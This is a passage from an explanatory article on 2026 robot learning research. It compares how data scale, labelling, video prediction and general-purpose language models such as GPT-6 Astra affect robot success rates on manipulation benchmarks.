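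### GEN-1: from 64% to 99%

Five months later, Generalist released GEN-1, which it had trained on more than 500,000 hours. The pretraining data contained no robots at all, and the model then needed only about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist gives success rates for three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
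| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns show the effect of pretraining within one design, and it is large. The step from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because Generalist lists many changes besides more data and computation:

- changes to pretraining that get more out of the same computation
- new methods of training on individual tasks
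- reinforcement learning
- guidance from people
- a new way of running the model, including a form of attention fast enough for real-time control
- new robot hands and smoother low-level control

Generalist says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model. From GEN-0 to GEN-1, the training data only about doubled, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. Scale could still be the main cause, because a small drop in prediction error can sharply raise the success rate. To find out, Generalist would have to train the GEN-0 design on the new data or the GEN-1 design on the old data.

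GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row without help, which a robot with a 99% success rate would manage only about one time in eight. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. However, these are repetitive jobs, similar to work in a factory cell, where a robot doesn't need open-world generalisation. Generalist reports that the robot improvises when something goes wrong, for instance by using its other hand to regrasp a washer that has slipped. The company also says that some of the tasks it has tried fall short of 99%.

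### GEN-1.5: learning from one demonstration

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, is better evidence about unfamiliar tasks. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model has a 30-second memory. A person records a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds with hand-held grippers and puts it into that memory, and the robot tries the task immediately, with no change to the model's parameters. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small training steps on five minutes of data, its success rate rose to 83%.

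Nobody trained GEN-1.5 to learn from demonstrations or GPT-3 to pick up tasks from examples in its input, but both can. Gwern's scaling hypothesis predicts this kind of result. However, Generalist changed the architecture and the algorithms several times during more than eight months of pretraining, so the result does not isolate the effect of scale.

It is also uncertain how new the tasks were. Generalist did not deliberately add them to the pretraining data, but recordings from thousands of homes and workplaces must include many jars and zips. The ten training steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, and the company compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

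Some of the behaviour is harder to explain that way. After five minutes of demonstrations with a brush, the robot used a banana to sweep a block into a bowl. When given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it in. Generalist searched descriptions of 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing that closely resembled this. After separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking out money, the robot also worked out the movements needed to join the two. These are examples of combinatorial generalisation, but Generalist shows them in selected videos without success rates.

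The remaining errors would compound over longer tasks. If a kitchen task needs five such skills in sequence and each succeeds independently 59% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 7% of the time. Its success rate rises to 39% if each skill succeeds 83% of the time, and to 95% if each succeeds 99% of the time.

### Independent tests with egocentric video

Generalist's evidence comes from its own posts about its private data. The closest independent study is *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and two American universities. The team pretrained a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction to movements, on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand, and the team converted these into the joint angles of a robot hand with 22 movable joints.

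They then varied only the amount of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and measured the error in predicting hand movements in new videos. Their fitted law was

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours, but it must be in thousands of hours, because otherwise the error would be negative beyond about 3,000 hours. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002, from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The line would reach zero at about three million hours, so it too must flatten eventually. *Motus2* found the same logarithmic pattern between 2,000 and 20,000 hours.

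As error fell by about 37%, performance on real robots improved much more. The team fine-tuned each model on five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and showed no sign of levelling off. The score gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 does not mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tests the effect of data alone more strictly. It kept the architecture, the robot data and the number of training steps fixed and added between zero and 7,831 hours of egocentric recordings. The success rate on four real tasks rose with every increase, so more data helps a fixed design, at least up to tens of thousands of hours.

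But the kind of supervision mattered in EgoScale too. A model that learned only wrist movement from the same videos did poorly on every task and often gripped tools too weakly. Predicting fingertip positions worked better but inconsistently, and predicting the robot hand's joint angles worked best.

Zheng and colleagues also added a middle stage of training on 344 tabletop tasks, with about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings made with matching cameras. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. Models that skipped either the middle stage or the large-scale pretraining failed. In *Motus2*, a similar stage raised average success from 51% to 84%. A few hours of well-matched data can therefore help more than thousands of extra hours of ordinary video, once a model has been pretrained on such video at scale.

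### Success in unseen places

None of these fine-tuned robots was tested in an unfamiliar kitchen. Zheng and colleagues overlaid an image of the intended starting scene on the camera view so that the tester could set up every attempt in the same way. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a robot that passes the test may still fail in a different room.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested robots zero-shot under out-of-distribution conditions. On one robot, the success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 22.6% with 1,200 hours, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. The larger runs may also have used more computation, but that is part of scale too, so the result still supports scaling. Scale helped almost every skill, but the robots failed all 240 trials of opening or closing zips, whatever the amount of data.

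Training on a hundred times as much data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, but the robot still failed more often than it succeeded. GEN-1 reached 99% on its three tasks with an hour of task-specific data. A developer who sees only the 99% figure could badly overestimate how well the robot would do in a new home.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a cheaper way to prepare a robot for new homes. They fine-tuned π0.5, a model by the company Physical Intelligence, on robot data for familiar versions of each task. They trained a second model on the same data plus three to five hours of first-person video per task, which showed something missing from the robot data.

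| Task | What only the human video showed | Score without human video | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the test home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | the rule of sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The benefit of human video depended on earlier training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the combinations of scene and task in their robot data. Human video did not help at 0% or 25% but helped considerably at 75% or more, and adding data from other kinds of robot helped further. The model's internal features for human and robot recordings also began to overlap, although no objective had been added to align them, so the model was presumably treating a person as another kind of robot.

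Supporters of scale can count this as an ability that appeared only with enough data. But the amount and variety of the robot data grew together, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. The egg-sorting task is evidence for variety. The model didn't learn to sort by colour from more diverse robot pretraining alone, because no robot recording showed it, but it did learn when five hours of human video were added.

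The human video also came from the home where the team tested the robot, so the training data included that home even though the robot had never been there. The scores of 32% and 25% are therefore the ones that measure performance in an unfamiliar home, and they are low. Filming for a few hours in each customer's kitchen might work commercially, but it would avoid the problem of open-world generalisation without solving it.

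### Whether robotics will follow language models

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), Kyle Vedder argued that robotics is following the same path as language models. Language models began by imitating web text, moved on to carefully chosen examples, and now use most of their training computation for reinforcement learning. Vedder places robotics between the first two stages and calls it "science rich and data poor", because researchers know that scale matters but have nothing like the web to train on. He points to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained partly on egocentric video and teleoperation, as a sign of convergence, since it can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

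Vedder explains that web text worked so well because almost every new page contained something new, so larger models did not simply memorise their data. The same reasoning applies to robots. A warehouse of operators folding the same towel would not provide that variety, however many hours they worked.

Vedder expects Sutton's lesson to hold, but he does not think that imitation at scale will be enough. Imitation rewards a model for resembling its examples rather than directly for succeeding, and it does not require the model to learn which of its actions caused the result. People can correct a robot's mistakes and add the corrections to the training data, but they can't do this for every new task. He concludes that robots need reinforcement learning, which scores whole attempts by their outcome. GEN-1 fits this view, since Generalist used reinforcement learning as well as imitation, which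 changed the training objective and not only the scale.

Practising on real robots is slow and breaks things, so Vedder wants developers to reconstruct real scenes in a conventional simulator, train there, and move the result back to the robot. This depends on simulating contact accurately, which Goldberg considers one of the field's great unsolved problems. GEN-1.5 can already copy a demonstration from a simulator, although its pretraining contained no simulated data. But that demonstration only has to show the task, whereas a robot that practises in the simulator would also learn any errors in how it models friction.

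## Robot models that changed what is predicted or how the task is specified

Most robot models learn to predict the next movement from camera images and a written instruction. In 2026 several teams specified the task differently or trained the model to predict more than movements. Some of their experiments used the same recordings and changed only the supervision, so they show more clearly than GEN-1 did what each change contributed.

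### Showing the robot where to touch

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues) replaces the language instruction with a contact point, the 3D coordinates where the robot's fingers should meet the object. An instruction such as "pick up the mug" does not specify whether to grasp the handle or the rim.

Labelling the recordings is almost automatic. A person picks up objects with a hand-held gripper that carries an iPhone, which records colour images, depth and its own movement. Software finds the moment when the fingers stop closing, a sign that they have gripped something, and takes the midpoint between them as the contact point. It then uses the phone's recorded movement to calculate where that point lay relative to the camera in every earlier frame. When the robot is working, somebody clicks on the object in the first camera image, and a depth reading turns the click into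 a point in space.

The team recorded 20,365 demonstrations of about four seconds each, 23.1 hours in total, in 424 environments. It used them to train separate policies for picking up objects, opening doors and drawers, and closing them. The model has 52 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. The tests used 25 new objects in five new scenes, including a kitchen, and ten new cabinet doors and drawers, with ten attempts at each.

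| Skill | First try | Up to ten retries | Specialist system on the same type of robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 83% | 90% | 47% (AnyGrasp) |
| Opening | 81% | 91% | 58% (Stretch-Open) |
| Closing | 96% | 98% | none tested |

On another robot arm, with ten new objects, the contact policy succeeded in 81% of its pick-up attempts and π0.5 in 25%. Cui and colleagues estimate that generalist models train on 1,000 to 10,000 hours of data or more. But π0.5 can attempt many tasks that the contact policies can't. It also used a different gripper and cameras, and the team had tuned its own system for the specific skill it tested.

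A more informative comparison trained the same network on the same recordings without the contact point. This network picked up objects 14% of the time, opened doors and drawers 8% of the time and closed them 58% of the time. A network that received the point but no image succeeded 63%, 6% and 28% of the time on the same tasks. Removing the point probably lowered success partly because the robot could not know which object the tester wanted. The team did not compare the point with a written instruction given to the same network, so we don't know how much better a point is than words.

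In the main tests, a person chose the contact point. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that can point to things in pictures, chose it instead, the success rates were 81%, 80% and 97%. The robot therefore does not need a person, but it still needs a large model trained on web-scale data to recognise "the red mug", and the figure of 23 hours does not include that training. In simulated scenes, policies that relied on such a model picked up the wrong object more often as clutter increased, while policies given the correct point did not.

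Three skills also cover only a small part of housework. Cui and colleagues combined them using a language model that chooses which to use next. The robot cleared a table in all ten trials but fetched a bag of coffee beans from a cabinet in only six, mostly because the model that checks each step accepted a half-open door as open. The method does not yet handle folding a shirt or unscrewing a jar, which take two hands and several contacts.

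### Labelling how well each recording went

Large collections of robot recordings include clumsy and failed attempts. If 30% of the recordings of shirt folding show neat work, a model that imitates all of them will fold neatly only about 30% of the time. Developers therefore usually discard the poor recordings, losing whatever the model could have learned from them about cloth. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) kept the poor recordings and labelled them.

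π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters. Its predecessors, including π0.5, received only a short description of the task in words. The prompt for π0.7 can also contain:

- the current step, such as "open the fridge door"
- the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake
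- subgoal images, which show what each camera should see a few seconds later

In training, the labels describe what actually happened, and people supply the scores. On a real task, the operator always asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast speed, and a separate image generator produces the subgoal images. That generator started from a model pretrained on web pictures, so the robot can use what it learned from pictures that contain no robot. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the model also works without them.

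To test the labels, the team ranked its laundry recordings by quality and speed. It then trained eight models from scratch, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, although the average recording got worse. Without labels, adding the poorer recordings could lower performance. Each pair of models used the same architecture and recordings, so the labels determined whether more data helped.

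Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks substantially reduced success on short unseen tasks, while a model trained without a random 20% did much better. The subgoal images helped less consistently. They were essential for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, because every training recording showed food moving the other way. On short new tasks such as spinning a desk fan, the model did about as well with words alone.

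π0.7's best zero-shot result came from a large two-armed robot for which the team had collected no laundry recordings. It folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with that robot managed 80.6% by remote control. π0.7 also gripped the cloth vertically, which suited the longer arms, whereas the operators of the smaller robots in the training data had often tilted the gripper.

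Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. π0.7 needed help with longer tasks. It could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer from a single instruction, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The team then trained a second model to give those instructions, which let the robot do the task without a person's help and required no new recordings of movements.

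The tasks were "unseen" only in the sense that the team had not deliberately collected data for them. Similar appliances appeared in its human videos and outside datasets, and Ai and colleagues admit that nobody can easily check such a large collection for related skills. π0.7 also has a visual memory and different training data from π0.5, so its lead over π0.5 does not measure the effect of the prompts alone. Physical Intelligence still expects customers to supply data for real deployments. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service through which they upload their own recordings and fine-tune the company's latest models.

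### Predicting the video along with the movement

A vision-language-action model learns which movement came next in a recording, but its objective never requires it to predict what the movement will do to the mug. A world action model predicts both the future video and the movements. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe how this splits the problem in two:

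P(video, movements) = P(video) × P(movements given the video)

Both factors also depend on the camera images so far and the robot's joint positions, but only the first depends on the instruction. Given "pick up the mug", the first factor favours frames in which the gripper closes round the mug and lifts it by, say, ten centimetres. The second, called inverse dynamics, gives the joint movements that would raise the gripper that much. One network learns both factors together.

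This split explains why varied recordings might be enough. A model that maps images directly to movements usually needs many demonstrations of the same task, because it must learn from them how movements affect objects. A pretrained video generator has already learned much about how scenes change, so robot recordings mainly have to teach it inverse dynamics. Varied recordings suit this because an hour of wiping, stacking and opening drawers covers more kinds of movement than an hour of lifting the same mug.

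Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA built DreamZero from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, the generator that GenCeption adapted for perception. DreamZero plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. After each stretch, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors do not accumulate as they did in the orbit models. The first version took 5.7 seconds to plan each stretch, which was too slow to control a robot, and the team cut this to 0.15 seconds.

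The DreamZero team collected about 500 hours of recordings in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. A typical recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 small steps. The team then tested DreamZero in other places with new objects, against two vision-language-action models with publicly available weights, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. Both were pretrained on thousands of hours of other robot data, then trained on the same 500 hours.

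DreamZero averaged 62.2% on familiar tasks, with credit for partial progress, compared with 27.4% for the better of its two rivals. On ten tasks missing from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. In tests on a second robot, DreamZero got 49% of the way through unseen tasks but finished only 22.5% of them, while GR00T N1.6 finished 12.5% and π0.5 finished 7.5%.

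Smaller training runs examined the causes, using easy pick-and-place tasks:

| Model | Parameters | 500 hours of recordings | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 14 billion | varied | 50% |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | repeated demonstrations of 70 tasks | 33% |
| DreamZero | 5 billion | varied | 21% |
| Vision-language-action model | 5 billion | varied | 0% |
| Vision-language-action model | 14 billion | varied | 0% |

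More varied training data helped even when the number of hours was the same, as it did in Kang's simulator and Kim's Atari games. Increasing model size helped the world action model, DreamZero, but not the other design, so the benefit of size may depend on what a model is trained to predict. However, DreamZero started from a video generator, while its rivals started from networks pretrained mainly on still images and text. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of predicting video during robot training from the effect of pretraining on video.

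DreamZero's advantage was also smaller when the recordings were repetitive. After training on 33 hours of shirt folding or 40 hours of table clearing, the pretrained models it was compared with did about as well.

When DreamZero failed, it had usually predicted a video of the wrong future and then carried it out faithfully. Ye and colleagues find this encouraging, since better video generators should make better robots. But the robot also inherits the generators' weakness in physics, which the tests with falling and colliding objects exposed.

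### Scaling up video that contains no movements

A world action model can learn the first factor from video that has no record of joint movements, so it can train directly on egocentric video. Ye and colleagues tested this with only 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unseen tasks. DreamZero's average progress on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%, though each figure is uncertain by about 8 to 10 points and the video showed the same tasks used in the test.

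In *ZimaBlue*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with about 120,000 hours of video. They started from a smaller Wan generator with five billion parameters and trained it in three stages. It first learned to predict what happens next in egocentric and robot video, without movement data. It then learned to predict video and movements together from about 6,000 hours of recordings of several kinds of robot. Finally, it trained on DROID, a public dataset of about 350 hours recorded with the arm used in the tests.

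The tests covered 12 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model had seen no demonstrations of these tasks in the same setting. Eight tasks took place in ordinary laboratory conditions, and the other four added flashing lights, unfamiliar tablecloths or distracting objects. All versions of ZimaBlue had the same final training and differed only in their earlier training data.

| Model | Data before the final stage | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions | All 12 tasks |
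|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZimaBlue | none beyond the Wan generator | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| ZimaBlue | 6,000 robot hours | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| ZimaBlue | the same plus 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| ZimaBlue | the same plus 120,000 hours of video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |
| π0.5 | more than 10,000 robot hours, plus web data | 65.4% | 32.5% | 54.4% |
| DreamZero | none beyond the Wan generator | 61.7% | 37.5% | 53.6% |

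The first 60,000 hours of video helped most in ordinary conditions. The second 60,000 added only five percentage points there but 22.5 under changed conditions, where coverage of rare situations matters more. The 22.5-point gain comes from 23 successes in 40 attempts instead of 14, so its exact size is uncertain. The trend is still good evidence that scale improves robustness once the design can use the data.

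π0.5 and DreamZero were nearly level in these tests, although DreamZero had clearly beaten π0.5 in NVIDIA's own. The tasks differed, and DreamZero may do best on movements that are entirely new. Still, the near-tie suggests that predicting video is not a decisive advantage by itself. ZimaBlue without the extra data did worse than π0.5 and overtook it only after tens of thousands of hours of video.

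ZimaBlue also benefited from a change in architecture. Its large network is slow, so Wu and colleagues added a small one with 0.5 billion parameters that uses the large network's internal features and the latest camera image to correct the movement. The small network raised the fully pretrained model's success rate from 63.9% to 77.8%. This gain of about 14 percentage points is slightly larger than the 11 points from doubling the amount of video.

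More video did not make ZimaBlue robust to camera changes. On a simulated benchmark, it succeeded only 58% of the time when the camera was moved to a new position, compared with 78% for π0.5. Fine-tuning on examples with varied conditions, including moved cameras, raised ZimaBlue's score to 95%. Other developers are training on even more of this kind of data. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a world action model pretrained on more than a million hours of egocentric video.

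### The problem of turning experience into lessons

In June 2026, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, argued that the world already contains plenty of physical experience and that robotics lacks ways to make it usable. A video of somebody putting a cup on a tray shows the goal and the result. It doesn't record the forces, the moment of contact or the movements that a particular robot would need, and it carries no score for success. Karcini and colleagues propose four missing components:

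- **A data engine** that labels recordings automatically with contacts, stages of the task, changes to objects, and success or failure.
- **Retargeting** that preserves the effect of a person's action on the world. If a person opens a drawer by hooking two fingers under the handle, a robot with a flat gripper should match how far the drawer moves and can ignore the finger angles.
- **World models** that predict physical consequences, such as whether the drawer will jam or a cup will slip, as well as plausible pictures.
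- **A deployment loop** that turns a robot's own failures and people's corrections into rewards and new training data.

They report no experiments, but the other results are relevant to their argument. The contact policies are a small example of automatic labelling that works. Software found the contact point in most of the recordings, and that one label raised picking success from 14% to 83%. People still had to provide the scores that let π0.7 learn from poor recordings, and they would struggle to score a million hours. EgoScale also supports the case for retargeting, because its robots learned best when the team converted human hand movements into the joint angles of the robot's hand.

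ZimaBlue is the main evidence against the view that raw video is of little use until somebody grounds it. Its first stage used no labels for contact, hand position or success, yet the extra video raised zero-shot success by more than 30 points. But ZimaBlue did need thousands of hours of robot recordings to connect video with movement. Its remaining failures included losing contact with an object, knocking it out of place, and not moving on after completing a step. These failures involve the kinds of information that Karcini and colleagues want to extract.

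Some developers add physical information to what the model predicts. In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a world action model to predict three-dimensional geometry and DINOv3 features as well as images. They report beating the strongest competing model by up to two to six times on precise two-handed tasks.

### Whether these changes replace scale

The contact policies come closest to replacing scale. On three short skills, policies trained on 23 hours of well-labelled recordings beat a model trained on thousands of hours, but they rely on large pretrained models for recognition and planning. In the other cases, the change in supervision determined which data could be scaled. Quality labels made poor laundry recordings useful, and predicting video let models learn from recordings without movement data. Scale then produced much of the gain. ZimaBlue's success rate, for example,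 more than doubled while its design stayed the same.

More than one design can make use of more data. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated kitchens, ZimaBlue averaged 49.5% and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 averaged 57.4%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a vision-language-action model trained on 100,000 hours of real robot data, about 17 times as much as ZimaBlue used. With enough robot recordings, the older kind of supervision can still do better, so the main advantage of predicting video may be that it replaces expensive robot recordings with cheaper video.

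To settle the matter, researchers would have to train both designs on the same 120,000 hours of egocentric video, with software estimating the hand movements for the vision-language-action model, as in EgoScale. Both designs still fail most of the time on the kitchen benchmark's multi-step tasks that were missing from training, where Xiaomi's model succeeded 32.1% of the time and ZimaBlue 16.5%.

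## General-purpose language models controlling robots

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, unlike π0.7, DreamZero and ZimaBlue, but in September 2026 it briefly ranked above every specialised model on a public robot benchmark.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had introduced that benchmark in July, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on real robots, and tested 30 robot models on it. The simulated robot has two arms and works at a table. Twelve of the simulated tasks vary the background, lighting and objects, with up to 25 distracting items. Six test memory, for example by making the robot pick out the kind of object that went past earlier on a conveyor belt. The other 24 test precision, long sequences of steps and open-ended instructions.

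These tasks were hard even for models built to do them. By 10 September, the leaderboard for the simulated tasks listed 40 robot models. Averaged over the five groups of tasks, the best model, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.3% of attempts and π0.5 in 6.9%. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) then gave Astra 50 attempts at each simulated task, with no fine-tuning, and it succeeded in 22.5%. Astra's lead was short, and by 1 October Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, was already describing it in the past tense.

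### From camera images to joint angles

Astra controls the robot in turns. On each turn it receives the instruction, the positions of both grippers, a text record of the attempt so far, and three pictures, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It gets no depth readings or object coordinates, so it must estimate distances from the pictures. After reasoning about the scene, it outputs a target for one or both grippers. A full target for one gripper has seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far to open the fingers.

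To lift a mug, Astra might output commands to place the open gripper 10 cm above the handle, lower it 8 cm, close the fingers and raise it 20 cm. Ordinary software works out which joint angles would put the gripper at each target, a geometry problem known as inverse kinematics, and moves the arm. The next message to Astra includes new pictures and how far the gripper missed its target, so Astra can correct the error. The software keeps pictures from only the last two turns, so Astra has to write down anything it will need later.

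Astra's movements are coarser than those of a robot model such as π0.5, which produces a run of many small movements each time it looks at the scene. When *Mem4Act* (2026) used Astra as a baseline on a real two-armed robot, the controller made at most 15 adjustments of up to 2 cm for each of Astra's decisions, at 30 adjustments a second. Each decision therefore moved a gripper at most 30 cm and lasted at most half a second. *Mem4Act* used no task-specific training for any of the systems it compared.

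The interface does not explain Astra's success on RoboDojo. When Zhang and colleagues connected two other language models to the same software, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%. However, all three language models, unlike the robot models, received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. They could also think without using up any of the simulator's limited steps.

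### Understanding a task and carrying it out

Astra's average hides very uneven results:

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 14.7% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.5% |

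Astra outperformed the best robot models on tasks where the main difficulty was working out what to do. It solved an equation with blocks in 40% of attempts and arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60%, compared with 0% and 4.7% for the best robot models. The robot models did better where the main difficulty was the movement. The best of them built a tower in 79% of attempts and inserted tubes into a rack in 59%, compared with 2% and 0% for Astra. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra could identify the right tile but failed all 50 attempts, while the best robot model succeeded in 90%.

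Open-ended instructions mostly test combinatorial generalisation, because they combine familiar words, objects and movements in new ways. Astra's advantage on these instructions is good evidence that general training helps with the part of open-world generalisation that robot recordings cover worst. The kitchen robot needs this ability to work out which mug somebody means by "the one I used this morning", but it also needs to make precise movements, which Astra did badly.

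Zhang and colleagues describe the weakness as a lack of physical common sense about contact, force and collisions, but add that their tests cannot distinguish missing knowledge from poor perception or a limiting interface. The interface is a plausible cause of some failures, because Astra's commands specify where the gripper should go and how far it should open, but not how hard it should press. A better model using the same commands would still have no direct way to control force.

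Astra's good memory did not make it good at long tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) shows it repeating a sorting order it had watched and keeping track of blocks hidden under cups. But long tasks also require it to anticipate how each step affects later ones.

Astra succeeded less often when it was given a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues showed it one demonstration of the same task with the objects in different places, and compared 340 attempts with its earlier ones on the same layouts. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration used pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a text description. Astra may have copied positions that no longer fitted the scene. By contrast, GEN-1.5 often learned short tasks from a single demonstration, though it was tested on different tasks.

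Astra was better at learning from its own mistakes. The team took eight object-picking scenes that Astra had solved and altered the robot's inputs or controls without telling Astra. It still solved all eight with the pictures upside down, four with the directions of the coordinate axes reversed, and three with a random error averaging 10 cm added to every movement. In one of the four scenes it solved with reversed axes, it noted that it had estimated forwards and backwards the wrong way round. Eight attempts per condition are too few for precise success rates, but they show that Astra can sometimes recover from a change it hasn't been told about.

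### Tests on real robots

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Other groups had more success, mostly on simpler tasks. In a test reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*, 2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

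The broadest comparison is *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026), from Robocurve, a group that tests language models on physical robots. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six RoboDojo tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting three objects in a safe. Models got partial credit, so putting two objects in the safe scored 50%, while putting in all three and closing the lid scored 100%. Each attempt ended after 40 actions.

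Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with an average of 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5% at high reasoning effort and a few points more in its best configuration. These scores mostly reflect partial progress, and complete success was rare.

Stronger models wasted fewer actions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32 to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the bowl-stacking task, the bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave almost the same reading whether or not it held one. Stronger models checked their grip by trying to lift the bowl, and stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. Weaker models often went back to regrasp a bowl they already held, and succeeded in at most 25% of attempts.

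No model stood up both bottles in the hardest task. The bottles were so far away that the robot had to reach them with nearly straight arms, and the models rarely found a workable grip. Robots will often meet such awkward arrangements in open-world conditions, and more actions alone may not solve this problem.

Leet and colleagues fitted a trend to the record scores of models released between July and October and found that the scores doubled about every 54 days. The improvement was real, but the trend can't continue for long because scores can't exceed 100%, and 48.4% leaves room for only about one more doubling. Astra also graded the recordings of every attempt, including its own, which could have biased the scores.

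Later results support the claim of fast progress. In Ember-0, a benchmark run by the company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects models to reach the top of the benchmark soon. With 480 attempts per model, the 22-point gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison does not show whether OpenAI changed the model's size, its data or its training method.

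### Simulated rooms and a humanoid robot

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands and tested them on ten tasks. For each task, a model practised five times in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had ten attempts in new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

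GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, counting partial credit, and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7. In every navigation attempt, every model walked to its goal without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also got perfect scores for playing melodies on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

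Housework went much worse. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Laundry changes shape when the robot touches it, and a dishwasher rack leaves little space for a hand, both of which are ordinary problems in a kitchen. The need for precision alone does not explain the poor results, since fitting the part onto the cart also required precision.

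Writing code seems to help Astra control robots, as it did in one of the harnesses for unfamiliar games. NVIDIA tested it on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 66.3% when it generated the actions directly, compared with 51% for the specialised models. The harness therefore accounts for 8.5 points of Astra's lead of about 24, and Astra did better than the specialised models even without it.

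### Whether Astra learned from robot recordings

Reports differ on how Astra was trained. 机器之心 says it needed no special robot training, while Vedder says OpenAI pretrained it on prediction problems using egocentric video and recordings of teleoperated robots. Both could be true if "no special training" means only that nobody fine-tuned the finished model for the robots in the tests. But Vedder gives no source for the pretraining data, and his sentence about it cites only Robocurve's report on Astra's robot tests.

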